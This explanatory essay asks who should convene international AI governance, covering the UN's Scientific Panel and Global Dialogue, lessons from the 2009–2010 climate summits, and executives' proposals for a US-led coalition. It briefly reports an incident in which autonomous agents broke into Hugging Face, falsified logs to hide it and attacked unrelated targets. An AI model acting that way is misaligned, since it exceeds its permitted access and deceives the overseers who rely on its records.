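# Who should convene global AI governance, and whose expertise it needs

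## What it means to convene an international process

Convening an international process means inviting governments, and sometimes companies and experts, to talks aimed at common rules. The convener is the government or body that starts the process, sets its first agenda and decides whom to invite. No government or body is generally accepted as the convener for advanced artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should take the role, and about whether diplomats, independent scientists or the people who build the systems should take part.

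In spring 2023 three cofounders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a body for "superintelligence" like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the search for a single institution had faded within a year because the problems and actors were too varied and the geopolitics too complicated. The think tank instead expected a "regime complex", meaning overlapping institutions with different members. Because none of these institutions would have authority over the rest, more than one could act as convener.

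### The jobs behind "who should run it"

Running an international process involves at least seven jobs. The convener starts the process, and a host provides the venue. A chair runs the sessions and proposes compromises, while a secretariat prepares the papers and maintains continuity between meetings. Advisers supply evidence, negotiators make promises on behalf of their governments, and verifiers check whether the governments kept them. One government can hold several of these jobs, but it doesn't have to.

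The UN climate summits of 2009 and 2010 are a convenient example because *The management of multilateral negotiations* (Monheim, 2015) compares them using 55 confidential interviews with negotiators, UN officials, host organisers and observers. The members of the UN climate convention already met every year, so no government had to convene them. Denmark hosted the 2009 summit in Copenhagen and supplied its chair, called the president. A permanent UN secretariat organised the talks alongside the Danes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a separate body, assessed the science, and national delegations did the bargaining. Countries were still negotiating how to monitor their commitments.

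In Copenhagen the people in these jobs worked against one another. The Danish climate minister presided at first, but her team and the prime minister's office were bitter rivals, and her principal adviser resigned a few weeks before the summit. The Danes also had poor relations with the head of the UN secretariat. When heads of government arrived, the prime minister, who had been in office for only a few months, took over the chair. On the closing night he called for a vote on the compromise text and then admitted to the delegates that he did not know "your rules". The summit ended without agreement.

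Mexico hosted the next summit, in Cancún, and divided the work differently. Its president settled the rivalries among his ministries early and gave the chair to the foreign minister, an experienced diplomat, while the environment ministry supplied the substance. Monheim concluded that organisers need long experience of multilateral negotiation, but that deep prior knowledge of the subject does not appear to be crucial. If that holds for AI, a good chair need not understand how a model works, though the negotiators and their advisers may still need that knowledge.

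### Four tasks that need different people

The staffing also depends on what the process has to produce.

Assessing the science means establishing what AI systems can do and what could go wrong. It needs researchers whom all sides consider independent, and it usually goes better when they stay out of the bargaining. The co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI declined to recommend policies in their July 2026 report, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

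Writing technical standards is closer to engineering. The aim is a common procedure, such as a model test that gives comparable results in different laboratories. Writing one takes test engineers and measurement specialists, many of whom work for companies.

Negotiating commitments requires people who have the authority to bind their government and something to trade. Which countries should take part can depend on the issue. The Carnegie Endowment expects some issues to require every country and others to be manageable only among a few that share goals or have the relevant AI capabilities.

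A crisis leaves no time to convene an international process. If an AI system in one country breaks into a hospital network in another, one government has to call the other and reach someone who understands the message. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that it would probably need dedicated technical staff. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution added that news of an incident touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders. So although a narrow hotline doesn't need a treaty conference, it does need engineers, company reporting and access to national leaders.

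### Insiders, go-betweens and the three tracks

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An insider here means a current or former employee of such a company, or an outside evaluator the company has given employee-like access.

Insiders can bring to a negotiation first-hand knowledge of how AI systems and their safeguards fail. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A diplomat can learn that much from the news. The people involved probably also know which safeguard failed first, how long the staff took to notice, and what they had tried before, but they may never publish those details. The Carnegie Endowment complains that the private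 companies behind most advanced systems share too little information. Governments hold some of this knowledge too. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has agreements with several frontier developers to evaluate models before release.

Mediators are a familiar kind of go-between, carrying information and proposals between parties that distrust each other. Scholars of mediation describe three roles for them (Tallberg 2002, *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*). A communicator passes messages, a formulator drafts possible solutions, and a manipulator uses pressure or rewards to move the parties. Most scholars now accept that mediators are seldom impartial and that a stake in the outcome may even make them more effective, whereas early writers thought impartiality was essential.

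Diplomats sort talks into tracks by who takes part. Track 1 consists of official talks between governments. In *Conducting Track II Peacemaking*, Burgess and Burgess (2010) include private citizens whom a government appoints to mediate, such as former US president Jimmy Carter. Track 2 brings together academics, religious leaders, former officials and other private people, who can speak more freely because what they say commits nobody. Track 1.5 mixes the two, though usage of the term varies. In *Track 2 Dialogues*, Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) apply it to high-level meetings that officials attend in a quasi-official capacity. Burgess and Burgess also mention cases in which officials authorise private people to act as intermediaries.

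The boundaries can move during a single process. The Community of Sant'Egidio, a Catholic lay organisation, began its work on the war in Mozambique with ordinary track 2 activity, building personal relationships between the government and the Renamo rebels, and ended up running the peace talks.

### Why the first choices matter

Before negotiations begin, someone has to decide the agenda, who is invited, how decisions will be made and what stays private. The convener makes most of these choices, and the chair can adjust them later.

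An agenda can decide an outcome through the order of votes, as an invented example shows. Three delegations are considering three rules for new AI models: a licence before release, an independent test, or a duty to report accidents. Delegation A prefers the licence, then the test, then reporting. B prefers the test, then reporting, then the licence. C prefers reporting, then the licence, then the test. In head-to-head votes, the licence beats the test (A and C in favour), the test beats reporting (A and B), and reporting beats the licence (B and C). Each proposal loses to one of the others, so majority voting alone cannot settle the matter, and the result depends on the order of the votes. If the chair first sets the licence against the test and then puts the winner up against reporting, reporting wins. If the chair starts with the test against reporting, the licence wins, even though every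 delegation's preferences are the same.

Such cycles can arise whenever parties disagree along more than one dimension, as they do on most international questions. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, argues that this is one reason states let a chair control the agenda. But a chair also controls procedure and hears things in confidence that the parties do not tell one another, and Tallberg expects chairs to use both advantages for private as well as collective gain. Even the written procedural powers are considerable, since under the United Nations' guidance *The Chair's Activities in Guiding the Work of a Committee*, no delegate may formally speak without the chair's permission. In AI diplomacy, the agenda has already changed with the host. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, describes a shift from the risks of advanced AI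 at the 2023 summit in Britain to investment and adoption at the 2025 summit in Paris.

Much of what happened in Copenhagen depended on who was invited to negotiate. A group of 30 leaders worked out the final deal, and about 90 other heads of state and government had no part in it. The last session included only the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa. All the major powers supported the deal, but the excluded delegations objected to how it was made, and the conference merely "took note" of it. In Cancún, the Mexicans let any country join the small working groups. The first AI summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, were more like Copenhagen. Kakkar, Pielemeier and Hickok (2026), in *As the UN Launches its Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, call them small gatherings at which technology companies and the governments of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries,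 were conspicuously overrepresented.

The decision rule affects how countries form coalitions. Under majority voting, parties tend to form two rival camps, each trying to recruit just enough members to win. Under consensus, which many UN negotiations use, blocs first agree on a common position and then send representatives to bargain with other blocs. Consensus also lets small countries block a text that every great power wants, though how far they can use this power depends partly on the chair. On the last night of the 2010 climate talks in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to the final package. The Mexican foreign minister, who was chairing, ruled that there was a consensus anyway, and the other parties accepted it. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, argue that negotiators let a chair go beyond the formal role when they trust her to be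 competent and to act in everyone's interest.

Confidentiality can damage trust, but it can also help negotiators compromise. The Danes drafted a compromise text behind the scenes, and when it leaked in the first week it damaged trust in the presidency. But negotiators argued most constructively in a closed meeting of five countries on the last day, where they found a compromise on the core issues. People disclose the interests behind their positions more readily in private. Monheim advises holding small private meetings while telling everyone else who is in them, what their mandate is and when they meet. Track 2 and track 1.5 meetings often use the Chatham House rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

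It is hard to say how much of the difference between the two summits came from management. All of Monheim's interviewees called the Copenhagen process opaque, and 76% called Cancún's transparent, but the interviews he quotes date from 2011, when it was already known that Copenhagen had failed. Monheim acknowledges that Mexico also benefited from having the Copenhagen compromise to build on and from delegates' fear that another failure would end the UN process. His stronger point is that the main countries' interests and relative power had barely changed in a year, so changes in them cannot explain why governments adopted in 2010 much of what they had refused in 2009.

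### Two sources of distrust

Good management has limits when the parties are rivals, and the standard account of those limits comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when war is costly and some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off.

The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses the example of a strong country with an 80% chance of beating a weak one. If the disputed prize is worth 100 and each side would lose 10 by fighting, the strong country can expect 70 from a war (80 minus 10) and the weak one 10 (20 minus 10). Any settlement that gives the strong country between 70 and 90 is therefore better for both than war.

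The deal can fail if each side hides what it knows. The strong country might have a secret weapon and know that its chance of winning is 95%, so it will refuse anything under 85. The weak country, unaware of the weapon, puts that chance at 60%, so it expects 30 from a war and will concede no more than 70. No settlement satisfies both. The strong country could announce its strength, but its rival has no reason to believe it, because a country that was bluffing would make the same announcement.

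Negotiations can also fail because neither side can be sure the other will keep a promise. Two countries that agree about today's balance of power may still fail to settle if one expects the other to become much stronger, because nothing would then stop the stronger country from reopening the terms. According to the LessWrong essay, this is the greater danger with AI, since a country that expects its rival to develop superintelligence first may prefer to strike early. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, also thought that scholars had focused too much on hidden information, which often explains long conflicts poorly.

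Both problems also arise in talks about AI, though in a milder form than in war. A government may conceal how capable its best model is, or how badly a safeguard failed. A government that agrees to slow down cannot be certain that its rival will do the same. The two problems need different remedies, supplied by different people. A go-between who hears each side in confidence may spot a deal that neither can see, which is why Tallberg treats brokerage as a central function of chairs. But even a trusted go-between cannot make a promise binding. For that, the parties need a way to check compliance and a reason to fear being caught. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that talks with China on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", a goal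 that addresses only the problem of hidden information.

### The forums in December 2026

Several forums already compete for all or part of the convener's role. The UN has the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The United States and China have their Super Intelligence Dialogue, and the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is based in Shanghai. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park continue, with the next due in Switzerland in 2027. There are also the G7 with its Hiroshima AI Process, the AI for Good Global Summit and Global Commission, the World Summit on the Information Society Forum, China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, and the US-led Pax Silica initiative.

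## The case for the United Nations

The case for the UN rests mostly on its universal membership. It has 193 member states, and its Global Dialogue is the first forum devoted to AI governance that all of them may join. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, grants that the G7, the OECD and the AI summits can also bring governments together. But it argues that the UN's advantage is that it combines universal membership with political legitimacy and lets all countries meet on formally equal terms.

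Because UN member states are formally equal, each has one vote in the General Assembly, and small states can chair meetings. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Global Network Initiative, in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, saw that choice as an effort to shift influence away from the Western countries that have usually dominated such forums. Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, will chair the next Dialogue with South Korea.

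The argument appeals most to countries that build no frontier models, which is nearly all of them. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable ones. In a General Assembly debate summarised in UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and called for frameworks that "guarantee the fair inclusion of developing countries". Spain's representative said that AI demands frameworks "that no State can build by itself". Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador and co-chair of the first Dialogue, recalled in the United Nations' *Opening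 of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that many states had been "eager to finally have a say".

In practice, governments may not accept rules written without them, as the delegations shut out of the final deal in Copenhagen showed. Enforcing a rule against AI-assisted fraud, for example, would depend on police and courts in countries that will never train a frontier model. Some supporters therefore want the UN to do more than host a discussion. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) devotes a chapter to why the UN "must lead".

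### Two bodies under one resolution

In September 2024, UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a pact on digital cooperation, to create a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. They settled the details on 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members with three-year terms. It reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publishes one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs when it sees a need. Its reports should be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do.

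The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups once a year for up to two days, alongside an existing UN conference. The Panel must present its annual report there, so every government receives the same assessment at the same time. This most helps governments with no experts of their own. The resolution doesn't require governments to respond to the findings.

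The General Assembly convenes the Dialogues, and its resolution lists the subjects for discussion. The Assembly's president appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and they choose the main topics. The Panel serves as an adviser, and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates its secretariat. But nobody in this arrangement negotiates or verifies binding commitments. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel states that neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can regulate or enforce anything.

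The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a reporter asked about AI in the Gaza war, and Guterres said he hoped the Panel would help clarify how armies use the technology. The mandate does not allow the Panel to do this, and an incident involving nuclear command systems would also fall outside it.

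### Choosing the Scientific Panel

The UN held a public call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Its *Open Call for Candidates* sought outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, from machine learning to ethics or international law, for unpaid posts. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each place.

Three UN offices then reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology; UNESCO, its agency for education, science and culture; and the digital technologies office. The United Nations called this review independent, though staff from all three offices now serve in the Panel's secretariat. Guterres selected 40 names, taking discipline, region and gender into account and giving "due consideration" to candidates whom governments had nominated. He sent the General Assembly a single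 list in February 2026.

The Assembly would probably have approved the list without a vote, but the United States asked for a recorded one. On 12 February, 117 countries voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members did not vote. According to UNRIC, the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to return to its core work on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and to stop trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The resolution largely leaves out peace and security, the area where the UN's claim to authority is oldest.

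The members first met on 3 March and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computing. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

### Where the members work

The short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members* give most members' employers. Counting each person once, by main post, produces the following result.

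| Main post | Members | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| University or academic institute | 26 | Among them Montréal, Tokyo, Makerere and Princeton |
| Company | 7 | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Sberbank, Multiverse Computing, CoastGIS |
| Public research body | 3 | CSIRO (Australia), AI Singapore, Zhejiang Lab (China) |
| Civil society or media | 2 | PATH, Rappler |
| Employer not given | 2 | |

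The count is approximate because several members have more than one job. For example, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce is also a professor at Stanford, and Bengio runs a nonprofit. No member's main post is in a government ministry.

At least one member, Joëlle Barral, works for a frontier developer; she leads research at Google DeepMind. Maximilian Nickel of Meta could be a second if Meta's models count among the most capable. His listed work is on the alignment and governance of frontier AI. No member lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business but now directs Zhejiang Lab.

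Even these members can add only a limited amount of insiders' first-hand knowledge of what goes wrong, because the Panel's job is to synthesise existing research, which leaves out whatever developers keep to themselves. The Panel may consult outside experts informally, which is probably the easiest way for it to get such knowledge.

The Panel is also less geographically balanced than it looks. Six members have their main post at an American university, but the UN lists only two of them under the United States and the other four under Iran, Senegal, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis. These four may well bring knowledge of those countries to the Panel, but they work mainly in the United States, which already dominates the field.

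### Conflicts of interest

Candidates had to disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so throughout their term. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", which required each to promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. The UN doesn't pay members, so those who work for companies presumably still draw company salaries.

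In the negotiations that founded the UN's AI Panel, countries disagreed more about the role of governments than about the role of companies. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, describes the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative link to the Panel and more say in nominations, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping big technology companies at a distance, but Oweke doubts that this will work, because four of the Panel's 40 members have their main job at large American technology companies.

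The resolution also did not include rules of procedure. Governments could not agree on a detailed set, so the Panel has to write its own. In the UN-backed climate and biodiversity panels, by contrast, member governments decide such rules in plenary. When the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Britain urged them to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they agreed.

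Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no such account in the July report, and no declarations of individual members' interests. The report lists the donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not the amounts or conditions of their donations. Among other scientific bodies, the European Medicines Agency keeps members' declarations in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel has a standing committee review them in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can require members to step aside. They stress that they have no evidence that an industry has taken control of the Panel. Dignum sat on the UN advisory group that recommended creating the Panel, so the criticism does not come from opponents of the idea.

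Their most interesting complaint is that the Panel's claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on tests and forecasts by developers or people close to them, even though the Panel warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Limiting the number of company employees on the Panel does little to reduce this reliance.

Conflicts of interest can also be national. Ukraine abstained in February because its delegate saw a potential conflict of interest in the Russian member's links to Russian institutions. That member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank. In such a case, a promise to take no instructions is hard to check, and disclosure would only confirm what is already known.

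### The first Dialogue, in Geneva

The preparations took six months and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The technology news site IT-Online reported that governments were the only group to put capacity building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from whoever chose to write, so they are not a representative sample. The difference still matters for the choice of convener, because governments do the voting at the UN. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, China asked the new Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue".

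The two priorities overlap more than the ranking suggests, because most states lack people who can assess a frontier model. A programme that trained people in those states to test models would serve both, but one that only bought access to chatbots would do little for safety.

More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states took part, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries. The sessions covered the opportunities of AI, the gap between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States took part at working level, and Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption and economic growth. Some civil society groups were not fully satisfied with their access to the process and told the Global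 Network Initiative that some consultations had been "more monologue than dialogue".

López and her co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity.
- Gaps in infrastructure, data and skills call for investment and cooperation.
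- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of a system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

None of the four deals directly with control over the most capable models, although safety had its own session and the Panel had told the same meeting that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The scientists presented their evidence to governments, as the link between the two bodies was designed to ensure, but the governments' discussion did not produce a shared position on this point that the co-chairs could report.

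The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. The new co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to reach "common understandings" on the priority areas for AI governance. As the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains, the result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The General Assembly may use the same review to decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution sets no venue or date for a Dialogue after New York.

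### The lowest common denominator

A text that every country must accept can contain only what the least willing country will accept. The Center on International Cooperation calls this the UN's greatest challenge, since the broad membership that makes the process legitimate also makes agreement harder. The summary from Geneva supports this. Few governments would object to protecting children or closing gaps in skills, but the co-chairs reported that views still differ on what AI governance should cover, which problems should come first and which institutions should handle them.

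Supporters can reply that the first round was never meant to produce rules, and that a shared list of priorities would help on its own. It could also make narrower agreements easier, such as one on children's safety, which the centre found to be one of the strongest common themes. This seems a fair reply for subjects on which governments want roughly the same thing, but a list of priorities would not resolve their disagreement over limits on frontier models.

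Another reply is that the UN could take on a smaller role. At a private meeting of experts in July 2026, which Tanner and colleagues summarise, one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions without creating new frameworks. That would suit the overlapping institutions the Carnegie Endowment expects, but someone else would then have to convene the talks on binding rules.

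### Speed

The UN took about 21 months to get from the Global Digital Compact to the first Dialogue. In its report, the Panel cites a study in which leading AI systems can complete certain software tasks, and the length of the tasks they can handle doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, that length would have grown about eightfold over those 21 months. A forum that meets two days a year can hardly react to a new model or a serious incident.

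Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that the Dialogue would show that the UN is not "too slow to act". The Panel is better evidence of this, because it produced its report within about three months of its first meeting, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day session in person. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete a full assessment cycle, according to Oweke. Governments approve the climate panel's summary line by line, whereas the AI panel's findings don't need UN approval. This speed leaves less time for review, and the shorter briefs on single topics get even less scrutiny.

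The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may receive it too late. An annual report can shorten that wait, but it does not make governments decide faster. The General Assembly took eleven months just to agree on the terms of the two bodies.

### Washington's rejection

The United States let the resolution pass without a vote in August 2025. A month later Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told a UN debate that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). In February 2026 he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that governance must be local because countries have different needs, and that bureaucracy would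 hold back adoption.

The administration also has a strategic reason. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the White House is unwilling to give international organisations authority over standards that rivals such as China and Russia could help shape. By contrast, *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Beijing as consistently favouring international bodies and consensus. Each new Chinese endorsement of the UN process may make Washington more suspicious of it.

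Neither UN body has any control to exercise, which answers the charge of centralised control. That ought to reassure Washington, but it also weakens the claim that the UN could lead. The American position also leaves some room for cooperation. A State Department official said in June 2026 that coordinating on real-world harms had value, and an American delegation came to Geneva the following month.

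The United States also has influence through money. The resolution required the Secretary-General to support the two bodies "within existing resources". When Guterres presented the Panel to the press, reporters asked how an organisation running out of money could do this, and whether the United States would pay its dues. He replied that "obligations are obligations" and that he expected to find funding for a purpose of global interest. The Panel has since depended partly on its four donors.

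The UN could carry on without American support and might still achieve a good deal in capacity building or protecting children. Setting rules for frontier models would be harder, because the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the Panel's report. The experts at the July meeting agreed that American engagement would improve the prospects of any multilateral forum. They expected little of substance from the General Assembly that September unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to incidents caused by open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

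## The case for a coalition led by the United States

Some people want Washington to convene the process because rules for frontier models would have little effect without the United States. It would first agree on standards with its allies, then admit other countries if they accept the terms. The main advantage is leverage, since the US government can restrict who uses American models. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and can shape its rules. A small group of allies could also set stricter standards than the whole UN could agree on.

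### The proposals at Évian

The heads of three frontier developers proposed versions of this idea to G7 leaders on 17 June 2026, at a closed-door lunch during their summit in Évian-les-Bains, France. President Trump came with his secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury. About a dozen technology executives attended, and France also included India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt in the summit's discussions, according to Tanner and colleagues.

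Much of what is known about the lunch comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC. They said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, according to The Next Web's summary of CNBC's reporting, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei wanted the coalition's members to cooperate on structured access to frontier models (controlling who may use a model and for what) and to trade chips and critical components without China. He also proposed that they work together on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026).

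Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a forum that would set global standards for testing, impartially analyse capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. At this stage the United States was only a possible leader of the forum, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. An OpenAI official said Carney also compared Altman's forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created after the 2008 financial crisis. Carney, a former central banker, chaired the board for seven years. The comparison is awkward for a coalition of democracies because the G20 includes China and Russia.

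Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the countries and businesses in the room were "coalescing" around the idea, but he is not a neutral source because his company had proposed it. Nobody made a binding commitment, and several accounts describe the lunch as a conversation rather than a negotiation. The G7's earlier work on AI, beginning with the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, had also produced principles and codes of conduct but no enforceable rules.

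### Access in exchange for compliance

Altman told the AI summit in New Delhi in 2026 that the world might need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*). On 1 July that year, he proposed in the *Financial Times* a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others that was now explicitly "US-led" (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). To encourage cooperation, the forum would make AI technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. Altman also wanted it to restrain AI companies, whose commercial rivalry can lead them to take risks.

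Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a certification system that uses access to frontier models and markets as leverage. The forum would first agree on standards, such as how to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and then certify the countries and companies that meet them. People in a certified country could use the best models, and a certified company could sell to the other members. Countries and companies that broke the rules could lose that access.

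This threat works only if someone notices the violation. Inspectors can examine an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant, but outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains a model in a data centre. SiliconANGLE therefore calls enforcement the open question.

The Financial Action Task Force is a precedent for making access depend on compliance. The G7 set it up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted in financial markets. Brookings cites it in urging the G7 to accept the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society help write the standards and that these are enforceable. But a blacklisting hurts because almost every country needs foreign banks, so withholding frontier models would work as well only if they became about as hard to do without.

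An ally with no frontier developer would gain a good deal by joining. Its banks and hospitals could use advanced models to find security holes before attackers do. Its regulators could rely on shared test results without building their own laboratory, and its officials would presumably have some say in the standards. Under Amodei's version, it would also get a supply of chips and a promise of mutual defence against AI-enabled attacks.

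In return, the country would have to keep its AI laws compatible with the common standards. The European Union may resist this. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson as saying of its planned technology talks with Washington that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". Under Amodei's plan, members would also stop selling chipmaking equipment to adversaries, which would cost the Netherlands and Japan more than most. All members except the United States would come to depend on a foreign supplier. France might find certification especially hard to accept, because the United States would lead the forum and is home to the largest competitors of the French AI company Mistral.

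### From American regulation to a coalition

All three executives would build on institutions in the United States. In a written proposal published after Altman's, Hassabis suggested a body based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Developers would at first submit their models for review voluntarily, but review could later become a condition for entering the market. Critics fear that such rules would favour the largest companies.

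Amodei went further on domestic regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He called for the government to have powers like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block a model's release.

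Democracies would coordinate these rules in a coalition. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei wanted to make membership steadily more attractive and staying outside steadily less so. Like-minded democracies would form the coalition, less closely aligned countries could join once they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would follow. He insisted that each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, though a country that needs the chips might not feel free to refuse the standards.

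By September he had become convinced that developers also needed to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), were that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors and that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers had asked the US government to prepare for international "pacing", according to the think tank IFP.

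Amodei's plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier developer. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law prevents such agreements. The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons, and might later seek a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. He also argued that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate.

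The two essays imply different conveners. Under the June plan, China could join only by accepting standards that others had written, so the United States and its allies could convene without it. A speed limit needs China's consent, which gives China a claim to help set the agenda. Amodei does not require the three steps to happen strictly in order, so talks with China could begin before the coalition is complete.

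His follow-up essay on 30 November focused on US legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported that the essay included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. He still opposed a full pause, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

### A coalition without China

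A coalition could bind companies in its member countries and, to some extent, foreign companies that want to sell there. It could slow others down by withholding chips. But it could not stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model on the chips it already has, or from publishing one for anyone to download.

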